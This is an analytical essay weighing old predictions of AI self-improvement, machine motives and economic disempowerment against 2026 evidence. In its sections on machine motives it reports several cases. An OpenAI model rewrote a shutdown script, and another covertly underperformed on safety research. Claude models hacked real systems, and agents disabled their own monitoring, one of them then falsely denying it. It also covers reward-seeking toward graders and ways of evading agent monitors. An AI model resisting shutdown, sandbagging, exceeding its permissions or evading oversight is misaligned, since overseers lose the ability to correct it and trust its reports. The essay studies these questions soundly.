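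Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The figures also cover only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with one model making a large jump while the pace otherwise stayed the same. The case for sustained acceleration depends partly on models Anthropic has not released.

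Anthropic's own position changed during the year. Its safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

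In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this, but the statement is therefore a company forecast and shouldn't count as a second measurement alongside METR's.

### Longer tasks and lower loss

Evidence from outside Anthropic is more mixed. METR's finding that its time horizon doubles every 3.6 months looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler recalculated the doubling time to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). It changed by less than 10 percent, although the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

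In a runaway, however, AI would make its own development ever faster, so the doubling time should keep shrinking rather than stay constant. It is also unclear how to compare one doubling with another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

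METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, which are closer to what senior researchers do. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing which experiments to run takes a similar skill, it may be one of the steps that limit the total speed-up.

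OpenAI has published a different measure, its models' loss after pretraining, which is the first and usually longest stage of training. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the later model as someone choosing among 2.1.

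Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Human research and more computing could explain this acceleration without runaway self-improvement by machines. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, its models could have benefited from two years of human research and a large increase in computing all at once.

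The broader capability indices did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Until someone tests this hypothesis, the sevenfold figure describes one company's success at predicting its own code and does not show that AI progress accelerated sevenfold.

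OpenAI has more direct evidence of automated research. Its agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March and 46 percent in October, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Its coding agent also contributed to insights about pretraining.

### The case that this is the start

Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors forecast, now works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires making researchers far more than twice as fast.

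AI improves through more training compute and better methods. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so methods must have improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, making three times as much progress with the same computers takes nine times as much work, because the effect of extra work grows only with its square root. Keeping up the new pace takes still more work as researchers use up the easy ideas. Cotra estimates roughly ten times as much work, with wide uncertainty. If that multiplier keeps growing as models improve, she thinks a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

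Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate well. This is only weak confirmation, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey because it had too few respondents and coarse questions, and because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the doubling. Under the same assumptions, the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found across all developers would require only about three times as much work.

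Even a threefold gain would be a large change from the 1990s, when computers did little AI research beyond running the programs people wrote. It would also mean Good's process can begin long before a machine surpasses people at everything. Vinge allowed for this, as he thought people working closely with computers might reach superhuman ability more easily than computers alone. Anthropic in 2026 is closer to that picture than to Moravec's self-designing robots.

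### The case that it may level off

The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic got a large one-time benefit. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. AI agents were not good enough then to have caused this. In another LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun 2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models account for that acceleration and that Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, and Anthropic may have done so later because it took longer to learn what OpenAI already knew.

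A one-off gain at Anthropic would explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers. But it conflicts with METR's judgement that AI caused most of the current acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the evidence for that judgement. Anthropic's models should improve at a steady or slowing rate in 2027 if the gain was a one-off, whereas self-improvement should make the rate keep rising.

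Even if AI did cause the acceleration, it might not continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into stages: better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that better models supply more labour, but much weaker evidence that labour can replace computing power, because a shortage of chips for experiments might only start to matter when research is going several times faster than now. Some methods may also work only in very large training runs, so thousands of automated researchers would have to wait for bigger computers. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

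Companies could also choose to slow down. Vinge thought this hopeless, because every advance in automation is so valuable that a ban would only ensure someone else made it first. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work in September 2026. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Vinge's pessimism has been right so far, since Anthropic was accelerating its own development when Amodei made his appeal.

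### Verdicts on self-improvement

| Prediction | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copying: machines receive skills over networks (Moravec, 1993) | 2000 to 2010 | Held up for software, failed for universal robots |
| Automated research: a robot can carry out the order "make a smarter robot" (Moravec, 1993) | 2030 to 2040 | Not yet due |
| Runaway: each generation speeds up the next without limit | None | Too vague to score |
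| Superhuman intelligence within thirty years (Vinge, 1993) | 2023 | Failed |
| Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 (Vinge, 1993) | 2030 | Not yet due |

Automated research is ahead of Moravec's schedule. AI already does a substantial part of research work, more than three years before his fourth generation of robots was due to begin. His prediction will have held up when a model can take an order for a research project and complete all of it without people.

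The runaway claim is too vague to test because no finite record could show that a process has no limit. A testable version would need to include how fast the pace must increase and for how long. A single doubling of the pace at one company would not satisfy any reasonable version.

Vinge's prediction could still prove right or wrong in the four years left in his window. His argument depends on machines being better than people at the research that produces better machines, including judging what to try. If METR's results hold, machines can't do that yet. Someone could argue that Vinge has already been proved right because AI has solved mathematical problems that no human mathematician could, but solving those problems doesn't by itself meet this requirement.

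## Whether machines would have aims of their own, and whether rules could hold them

Faster AI research would be much less worrying if people could be sure what the resulting machines would try to do. Warwick expected intelligent machines to dominate people much as people dominate animals. De Garis thought nobody could predict what such machines would do. Moravec believed engineers would write the machines' motives and could therefore make them obey the law.

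An aim here means a result that a system keeps working towards as circumstances change. A chess program has the aim of winning because it keeps trying to win whatever its opponent plays, and it needs no feelings to do so. Similarly, Andrew noted in his review that Warwick accepted that machine minds might always differ from human ones but saw no reason to think this made them less threatening.

### Warwick and the treatment of animals

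Warwick's argument has four steps:

1. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than people.
3. People treat less intelligent animals badly, so they cannot count on more intelligent machines to treat them well.
4. By then, people will depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off.

He gave the third step in his 1995 talk to the British Association. Connor quotes him as saying that people can't rely on robots being "nice and generous" when people don't treat other animals that way.

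The comparison leaves out why people treat animals as they do. People farm pigs because they want to eat them, and that appetite came from evolution, not intelligence. A machine without any such appetite would have no use for a human farm, however intelligent it was. In his 1997 article, Warwick predicts human farms and human pets but doesn't explain why a machine would want either.

His book suggests the aim of self-preservation as an explanation. Engineers might build it in, most obviously in weapons, or machines that modify themselves might acquire it by chance. A machine with this aim will resist being turned off, so over time more of the surviving machines will have it. This is a reasonable argument from natural selection, but people also do some of the selecting. They copy the machines that serve them well and discard the rest, as farmers did when they bred docile cattle from wild ones.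 Which kind of selection has the stronger effect depends on whether people can recognise a machine that only appears docile.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, later gave a better argument for the same conclusion in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Almost any aim gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, even if it never evolved a wish to survive. A machine that is supposed to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so while it is off. An article in Scientific American uses this kind of reasoning against people who propose to "switch them off", arguing that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that too.

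Warwick's own article contains a good counterexample to his first step. Warwick wrote that if a person with 1,000 times the normal brainpower were born, people could weigh that person down with concrete and drop them in the Thames, and "the threat would be over". On this account, even that much intelligence doesn't bring dominance by itself. Warwick thought machines would be different because networks could spread their intelligence over a wide area and people would come to need them. His case therefore depends much more on the fourth step than on the comparison with animals.

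### De Garis and circuits nobody designed

De Garis based his argument on how he built machines, so he did not need to assume that they would want anything in particular. An engineer who uses artificial evolution has to measure how well a circuit performs but does not have to understand how it works. The method can therefore produce circuits too complex for anyone to understand, which de Garis considered its great advantage. The drawback is that no one can find out how such a circuit will behave in a new situation without testing it there.

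Even a small evolved circuit can be hard to explain. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes an experiment at the University of Sussex in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a low tone from a high one, using a 100-cell corner of a chip. The circuit worked almost perfectly, but a few of the cells it used had no wired connection to the output, and it performed worse when Thompson disabled them. They seemed to be affecting their neighbours through some physical property of the chip that an engineer would never have used. If people struggle to explain a circuit of this size, they have little hope of explaining a network with a billion artificial neurons.

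An artilect would also keep changing its own structure, so even thorough tests would apply only to an earlier version of it. De Garis therefore thought nobody could rule out that it would be hostile.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because being unable to rule something out doesn't make it likely. People can't inspect one another's brains either, yet they hire strangers and trust surgeons, because they have long experience of how people behave and because one bad surgeon can harm only so many patients. De Garis's worry is strongest for a new kind of mind with a great deal of power, where both protections are missing, but even there his argument doesn't show how likely the danger is.

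### Moravec's law-abiding companies

Moravec thought people could avoid the problem by choosing what the machines enjoyed. In 1993 he argued that enslaving a human takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance, because people have inherited needs that make them resist. "A robot can be constructed to enjoy the role", he wrote, citing worker insects and self-sacrificing mothers as examples from nature.

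His most detailed design was for the mind of a fully automated company. It has separate parts for working out what will happen and for deciding what is desirable:

- A planning module reasons about possible actions and simulates their results. It is immensely powerful but has no preferences.
- Conditioning modules, which are much simpler, give each predicted result a positive or negative value. Together they make up the company's character.
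- Built-in laws are conditioning modules that legislators require every company to have. Moravec suggested including perhaps the whole of corporate law, with weights to settle conflicts between one law and another.

The company then carries out the plan with the highest total value. While an ordinary company may obey a law because it expects the fine to exceed the gain from breaking it, Moravec's company would dislike the illegal result itself, even if nobody were looking. He expected such companies to have "no desire to cheat" and to be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

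He didn't rely on this alone, because accidents or human malice might still produce a rogue company. "Police" clauses would require the other companies to refuse to deal with it or, if necessary, to use force against it. Antitrust clauses would make any company that grew too large split into competitors, and other clauses would limit the powers that companies could sell to people. Only humans would vote, so they could keep amending the laws.

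### A rule obeyed in letter

Moravec expected companies to find "creative interpretations" of their laws at first, and thought a period of tuning would deal with the problem. An invented example shows how a company built exactly to his design could find such an interpretation.

Suppose an automated company makes a profit of $6 billion a year, and a built-in law requires it to pay half of any profit made on Earth as tax, which supports the human population. Its conditioning modules award one point for every billion dollars it keeps and deduct 100 points for breaking a law. The planning module comes up with three plans:

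| Plan | Money kept | Law broken? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the tax | $3 billion | No | 3 |
| Hide the profit from the tax office | $6 billion | Yes | −94 |
| Pay the company's own asteroid laboratory $6 billion for product designs, leaving no profit on Earth | $6 billion | No | 6 |

The company chooses the asteroid laboratory without lying or wanting to cheat, but the population receives nothing. A heavier penalty wouldn't help, because deducting a million points instead of 100 would lower the score for hiding the profit but leave the winning plan's score at 6.

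Legislators could close this loophole by requiring a fair price for the designs. The planning module would then search for the next-best lawful plan, and Moravec wrote that the reasoning programs of the 2020s would find solutions "of whatever generality, subtlety and deviousness is required". Each improvement in planning adds many more plans than an amendment removes. Tuning works only if people notice the loopholes faster than the companies find them, and before any of them does lasting damage.

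The voters tuning the laws would also be the companies' customers. Moravec expected companies to build ever more accurate models of human psychology and to steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He presented this as superintelligent machines doing their job, but did not discuss how it would affect voters' ability to notice that a law needed changing.

When Platt suggested that such companies would look for loopholes and cheat on their taxes, Moravec pointed to the police and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that these were a second set of rules for machines that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and that writing these laws would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

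Moravec expected the laws to fail eventually. A company's space division might outlive its parent company. It would operate far from people and taxes, where its built-in laws would seldom apply, and it would redesign itself without guidance from human voters. Moravec thought such machines might protect their characters by dividing their minds into a design that changed often and a "constitution" that rarely did. But they would sometimes alter their constitutions, and the more successful versions would spread. This is natural selection again, and it could lead to the machines Warwick described, which want to survive.

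Moravec's view was also closer to de Garis's than his talk of written motives suggests. He predicted that the learning robots of the 2010s would have many small conditioning programs, which would interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". Some combinations might endanger the people testing them, so he proposed screening them first in a simulated world. If people can't predict how a few hundred conditioning programs will interact, they can hardly be confident of predicting how all the provisions of corporate law would.

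### Loyal machines against rebels

Medvedev and Aldasheva, two critics of the takeover argument, replied that people would program machines to share human goals and would use other machines against any that rebelled. This resembles Moravec's police clauses and Andrew's objection that people would have machines on their side.

The article in Scientific American points out that if a badly designed domestic robot cooked the family cat for dinner, the industry would be out of business, so manufacturers have a strong commercial incentive to make robots understand what people value. This incentive works best for failures that customers can see, because a robot that behaves well only while somebody is watching would sell just as well as one that always does.

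Using machines to stop rebel machines works if the machines go wrong independently. If each of 100 machines has an independent 1 percent chance of turning against people, there will usually be about one rebel facing 99 loyal machines, and the probability that a majority rebel is less than 1 in 10^70. But if the 100 machines are copies of a single trained model, they probably share the same flaw. There is then a 1 percent chance that all of them rebel, leaving no loyal machines to stop them. Companies run thousands of copies of one model because copying costs so little. Moravec wanted his antitrust clauses partly to ensure diversity, but the clauses would help here only if the competing companies also trained their machines differently.

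Enforcing rules on machines also depends on detecting violations. AI companies already use models to monitor other models, and METR tested one such arrangement in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). In three weeks, with deep access to the system, two researchers found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring, though they did not find an agent rebelling. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

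### Training a model to please its grader

Nobody has built Moravec's automated company, but companies now train models by reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to test all three accounts of machine motives. In this training, a grader scores the model's behaviour. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs a set of checks.

A model could do well in this training either by trying to give users what they want or by working out what the grader will reward. The two approaches score equally when the grader is right, but graders make mistakes. If a user asks for a working program and the grader checks only ten examples, a model can get full marks by writing a program that handles only those ten. In such cases the second approach scores higher, so training favours it.

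Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for this effect in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run, taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Versions from later in the run followed the grader more often, though no one at OpenAI had written that preference into the model.

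*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why such habits spread. A habit of seeking reward earns reward in every training exercise, while a trick that works in only one exercise does not. The theory therefore predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour reward-seeking.

These findings support de Garis's general point that selecting machines for a score can produce motives their makers didn't intend. They give little support to Warwick, because siding with a grader is very different from wanting to dominate anyone. Siding with a grader could become dangerous if a model found it could score higher by taking control of the grading. Højmark and colleagues studied a training run without safety training, so their result doesn't show how strongly a released model seeks reward.

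### Resisting shutdown

A 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an American group that tests dangerous AI behaviour, also provides some direct evidence on Warwick's fourth step. Palisade gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sometimes rewrote the shutdown program so that it could continue, even in some runs where Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown.

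In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested that ambiguous instructions, rather than the self-preservation Warwick feared, might explain why the models resisted shutdown. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which mattered more. When the researchers made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. This fits Omohundro's argument better than Warwick's, since the models seem to have kept the computer on in order to finish their work. Omohundro's version is less sinister but only partly reassuring, because people want machines to have work to finish.

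### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while doing some safety research. To test this, OpenAI gave the model matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work was described as capability research and about 10 percent when it was described as safety research. It didn't tell anyone it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

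The tasks were matched, so their difficulty can't easily explain the difference. The drop appeared alongside signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work. Some safety research, such as teaching a model to evade monitors, does sound harmful out of context. OpenAI accepted that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right, but the model instead hid its reluctance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

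If ethical doubts did cause the drop, then a general reluctance to do harm, which people had tried to teach the model, led it to weaken research meant to prevent harm. Moravec worried about companies that obey the letter of a law while violating its purpose, whereas this model may have misunderstood what a purpose covered and applied it too broadly. But OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, so reward-seeking or some other side effect of training could be partly responsible.

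### Models that entered real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the Internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

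The models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic concluded that they discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it classed the behaviour as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the company wanted from its models. It found no attempt at concealment. Because a company has an interest in judging its own products mildly, the finding of misalignment is more credible than the finding of no concealment.

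In these cases the models pursued aims that people had given them, not aims of their own, and gave too little weight to signs that they would hurt people outside the test. Moravec described his first robots as "relentless in pursuing their tasks", which fits this behaviour better than Warwick's talk of domination. The cases also reveal a problem with Moravec's plan to screen dangerous machines in simulation. A simulated test is safe only if it is actually sealed off, and a machine that expects to be in a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

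In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviewed a prominent sceptic about what such incidents prove. The sceptics have a fair point about motives, since none of these cases shows a machine seeking power for its own sake. But a machine can be hard to control without seeking power, if it pursues something slightly different from what people intended and does so well enough that they find out late. All of these cases had that mismatch, and in OpenAI's case the monitors mostly failed to catch it.

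### Written rules and trained networks

AI companies now publish long documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Moravec used the word "constitution" in 1993 for the part of a machine's mind that rarely changes. The companies' documents work differently from his built-in laws, though they look similar.

In Moravec's design, the law is a working component of the machine. The conditioning modules calculate a value for every plan, and an engineer can open them, read the rule and change its weight. A language model has no such component. The company writes its document, then uses it to produce training examples or to grade the model's answers. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model usually behaves as the document describes. Nobody can point to the numbers that contain a given rule, or be sure that the model has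 learned the rule rather than something that resembled it during training. In Wright's (2026) view, it is clearer now than in the 1980s that neural networks are hard to understand and therefore hard to predict.

The contents have also moved away from Moravec's model. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept some firm boundaries and human oversight but removed much of its detailed style guidance. It argued that more capable models need judgement for situations that instructions don't cover.

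Faithfulness to intent directly addresses the problem of the asteroid laboratory. A company that considered the tax law's purpose would reject that plan even though no clause forbids it. But the machine then has to decide what people intended, and it can get that wrong. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so.

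Training on written principles can nevertheless change behaviour a great deal. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught o3 a short set of rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information, and trained it to reason about them before acting. In their tests, it then acted covertly in 0.4 percent of cases, down from 13 percent. Part of this improvement may be misleading, because the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that models behave better when they realise this. Moravec's tuning period would face the same difficulty with any company that could tell when it was being inspected.

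### Moravec's change of mind

Moravec no longer believes in the kind of control he described. According to Huxiu, he said in the 2026 interview that he had once expected people to decide every nuance of the machines' motives and code them into modules of the artificial brain, permitting some behaviour and forbidding the rest. Neural networks don't allow this because they grow from data. He thought restricting them would not work very well, because they already get around restrictions, and that people would have to make way for them whatever happened.

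The leading AI systems of 2026 contain nothing like Moravec's conditioning modules, so his premise that people would write machines' motives does not hold for them. Someone might still build machines with separate, readable values, and his prediction about automated companies is not due until around the middle of the century. Warwick's claim is also not yet due. According to Connor, he said in 1995 that machines able to out-think people could begin to take over the planet by the end of the twenty-first century. De Garis expected artilects by 2039. His belief that makers would not understand their machines already describes language models well, even though nobody evolved them by his method.

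Moravec's further conclusion, that people can't restrain the machines at all, goes beyond the evidence. The drop from 13 percent to 0.4 percent shows that training can restrain a model's behaviour considerably, though not reliably enough to trust it with everything. Moravec also has less reason than most people to look for a remedy. In the same interview, he recalled a debate in Germany in which Weizenbaum said that replacing people with machines was, in effect, genocide. The audience took Weizenbaum's side, but Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts forever.

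## Losing power through economic competition

Moravec thought people could lose their place in the economy while every machine still obeyed them. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, he described how this would happen and how everyone could then live comfortably on a lifelong pension funded by taxes on fully automated companies. The plan depends on voters keeping control of companies that no longer need them as workers, and he gave little reason to expect that they would.

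### From redundancy to retirement

Moravec began with the industrial revolution, when factories ruined people who had made goods at home and left millions of them competing for too few jobs tending the new machines. After difficult political changes, working hours halved, which raised demand for workers and pushed up wages. He did not expect shorter hours to be enough a second time, because robots would replace labour so broadly that the working day would have to shrink to almost nothing.

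Instead, he expected displaced workers to sell services, mostly entertainment, while robots ran primary industries such as farming and manufacturing. This works only as long as some people still earn money in primary industry and spend part of it on services. The service providers return that money to industry when they buy food and goods. As robots replace the remaining industrial workers, less money reaches the service providers, because robots don't earn wages to spend on services.

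Shareholders would still have money, since they collect dividends however few people a company employs. Moravec compared them to feudal lords, with robots as the serfs and most other people scraping a living in between. He thought a majority with votes and plenty of free time would refuse to live like that and would tax the automated companies. The US government could pay out this tax revenue through Social Security, the public pension system, by "gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth". He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, head of automation at the National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries.

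### Following the money

To see what the tax does, suppose 1,000 people live on an island, where 500 work on farms and in factories and 500 sell services. Each earns $40,000 a year and spends half of it on goods and half on services. The companies sell $20 million worth of goods a year and pay it all out in wages.

Robots then replace 450 of the industrial workers, who start selling services instead. The companies' wage bill falls from $20 million to $2 million, and the outcome depends on who gets the other $18 million.

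| Who gets the $18 million | Total income on the island | Income of a service worker | Goods sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial workers, before the robots | $40 million | $40,000 | $20 million |
| The companies, which keep it | $4 million | About $2,100 | $2 million |
| Ten owners, who spend it | $40 million | About $21,300 | $20 million |
| Everyone equally, through a tax | $40 million | About $39,100, including an $18,000 pension | $20 million |

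If the companies keep the money, most people become very poor even though the robots can make as much as ever. People spend half their income on services, and that spending becomes the income of service workers, who do the same, so each dollar of wages supports two dollars of income (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Wages of $2 million therefore support only $4 million of income, and the companies can sell just a tenth of their output at the old prices. Moravec expected prices to fall steeply, which would help anyone who still had some money. In what he called the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could buy.

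If ten owners collect the money and spend it as other people do, total income recovers completely. But each owner gets $1.8 million a year, while a service worker gets little more than half as much as before. The island therefore needs a tax to share the income, not to keep its factories busy, and the owners have a strong interest in preventing that sharing.

Moravec recognised that competition between countries would limit the tax. Automated companies would not need a trained workforce, so they could move to any country that offered land and raw materials at a lower tax rate. He thought communities that taxed too heavily would drive companies away and "learn modesty of expectation". If the island had to match a rival that charged half as much, everyone's pension would fall from $18,000 to $9,000. Moravec did not explain why this competition would stop while the pension was still enough to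 live on. Companies as a group need customers with money, but each company does best if the others pay the tax.

### No job that people do better

Moravec told Platt that by around 2040, robots would be at least as good as people at every job. That date has not yet arrived. Even if the prediction comes true, people could remain employed in jobs that machines would do better.

Suppose an hour of a robot's time is worth $500 in engineering or $50 in cleaning, and a person can do only $20 worth of cleaning in an hour. While robots are scarce, it pays to use them all for engineering and hire the person to clean. Once factories can make enough robots for both jobs, nobody will pay a cleaner more than it costs to have a robot do the same work. That could be less than a person needs to live on. Some people would still have work because customers prefer a human, roughly as Moravec expected of his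 entertainers.

Moravec also told Platt in 1995 that unemployment in Europe was up to around 15 percent and that "essentially this will never reverse", because people were already starting to live off productive machines. The rate in the European Union was actually between 10 and 11 percent that year, and by 2025 it had fallen to about 6 percent. Moravec mistook a bad decade for the start of a permanent change, which is a good reason to be cautious about the labour statistics of 2026.

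### Whether voters would stay in control

Moravec saw no reason to give robots the vote, which he called "one of the very few advantages humans retain". He expected voters to spend most of their political effort protecting their pensions, and he expected laws built into the companies to make the companies pay for them. He assumed, without saying so, that governments would keep doing what voters wanted after they no longer needed voters for anything else.

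*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) rejects this premise. Elections are only one reason why governments serve their citizens. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so they have to keep citizens reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, that reason disappears. Elections may continue, but officials will increasingly rely on AI for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws, and voters will find it harder to influence the result. A universal pension could make this worse, because a government can put pressure on people who have no other income.

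Losses in one area also make losses in others more likely. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for weaker rules, which let them automate faster. This can happen without any machine wanting power. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy was a historical "aberration" that arose because countries needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

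The two sides draw opposite lessons from states that depend on oil revenue. Moravec's best examples of a happy retired population were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign labourers did the work and citizens received free health care, education and undemanding government jobs. Kulveit and colleagues treat such states as a warning, because a government funded by oil needs to listen to its citizens less. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the tokens AI models process, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about the last two.

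Moravec was right that a state can support its citizens generously without needing their labour, but these citizens have little power to insist on that support. Kuwait had the strongest elected parliament of his three examples, and its emir suspended it in 2024. Moravec's other model was Switzerland, where voters have a great deal of power, but he acknowledged that most Swiss people work. None of his examples had a population that both lived without working and controlled its government, as his plan requires.

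Norway is a partial counterexample, since it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz largely accepts the danger but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. If he is right, governments might keep listening to people out of habit, law or conviction, though no country has tested how long that would last.

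### Who would lose power, and to whom

The main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that some people would still own everything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes posted online, argues that if AI systems earn no wages and own no property, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. It concludes that, unless the machines are misaligned, the most likely result is an extreme concentration of power among humans. It also questions how a few dozen political leaders and company heads could all lose control if they had honest, superintelligent assistants to warn them. It estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

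This objection is convincing about the few dozen leaders, but it doesn't save Moravec's plan, because most voters would lose their influence either way and his pension would depend on the goodwill of whoever remained in charge. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He considers it unlikely but serious, and also thinks AI could create great abundance and freedom.

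Owning shares would help only people who owned enough of the right companies. Someone whose savings were in a broad stock market fund could still fall behind if most of the growth happened in private companies or ones that did not exist yet. Albus's trusts would have the same problem unless their managers kept buying into new companies.

A legal paper, *How to Count AIs* (2026), takes a view closer to Moravec's. It proposes "A-corps", companies that AI would run for human owners, and considers the objection that they would gradually gain control of much of the economy. It answers that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI", and that governments can redistribute the gains, especially to people who lose their jobs. This answer is almost exactly what Moravec wrote in 1993, and it leaves open whether votes would still have much effect in such an economy.

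A takeover also has to last, so losing influence for a time does not count as one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and any realistic way to get it back. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules, so depending on AI does not by itself meet this definition. For example, a country that relied on automated companies but could still break them up would not have suffered a takeover.

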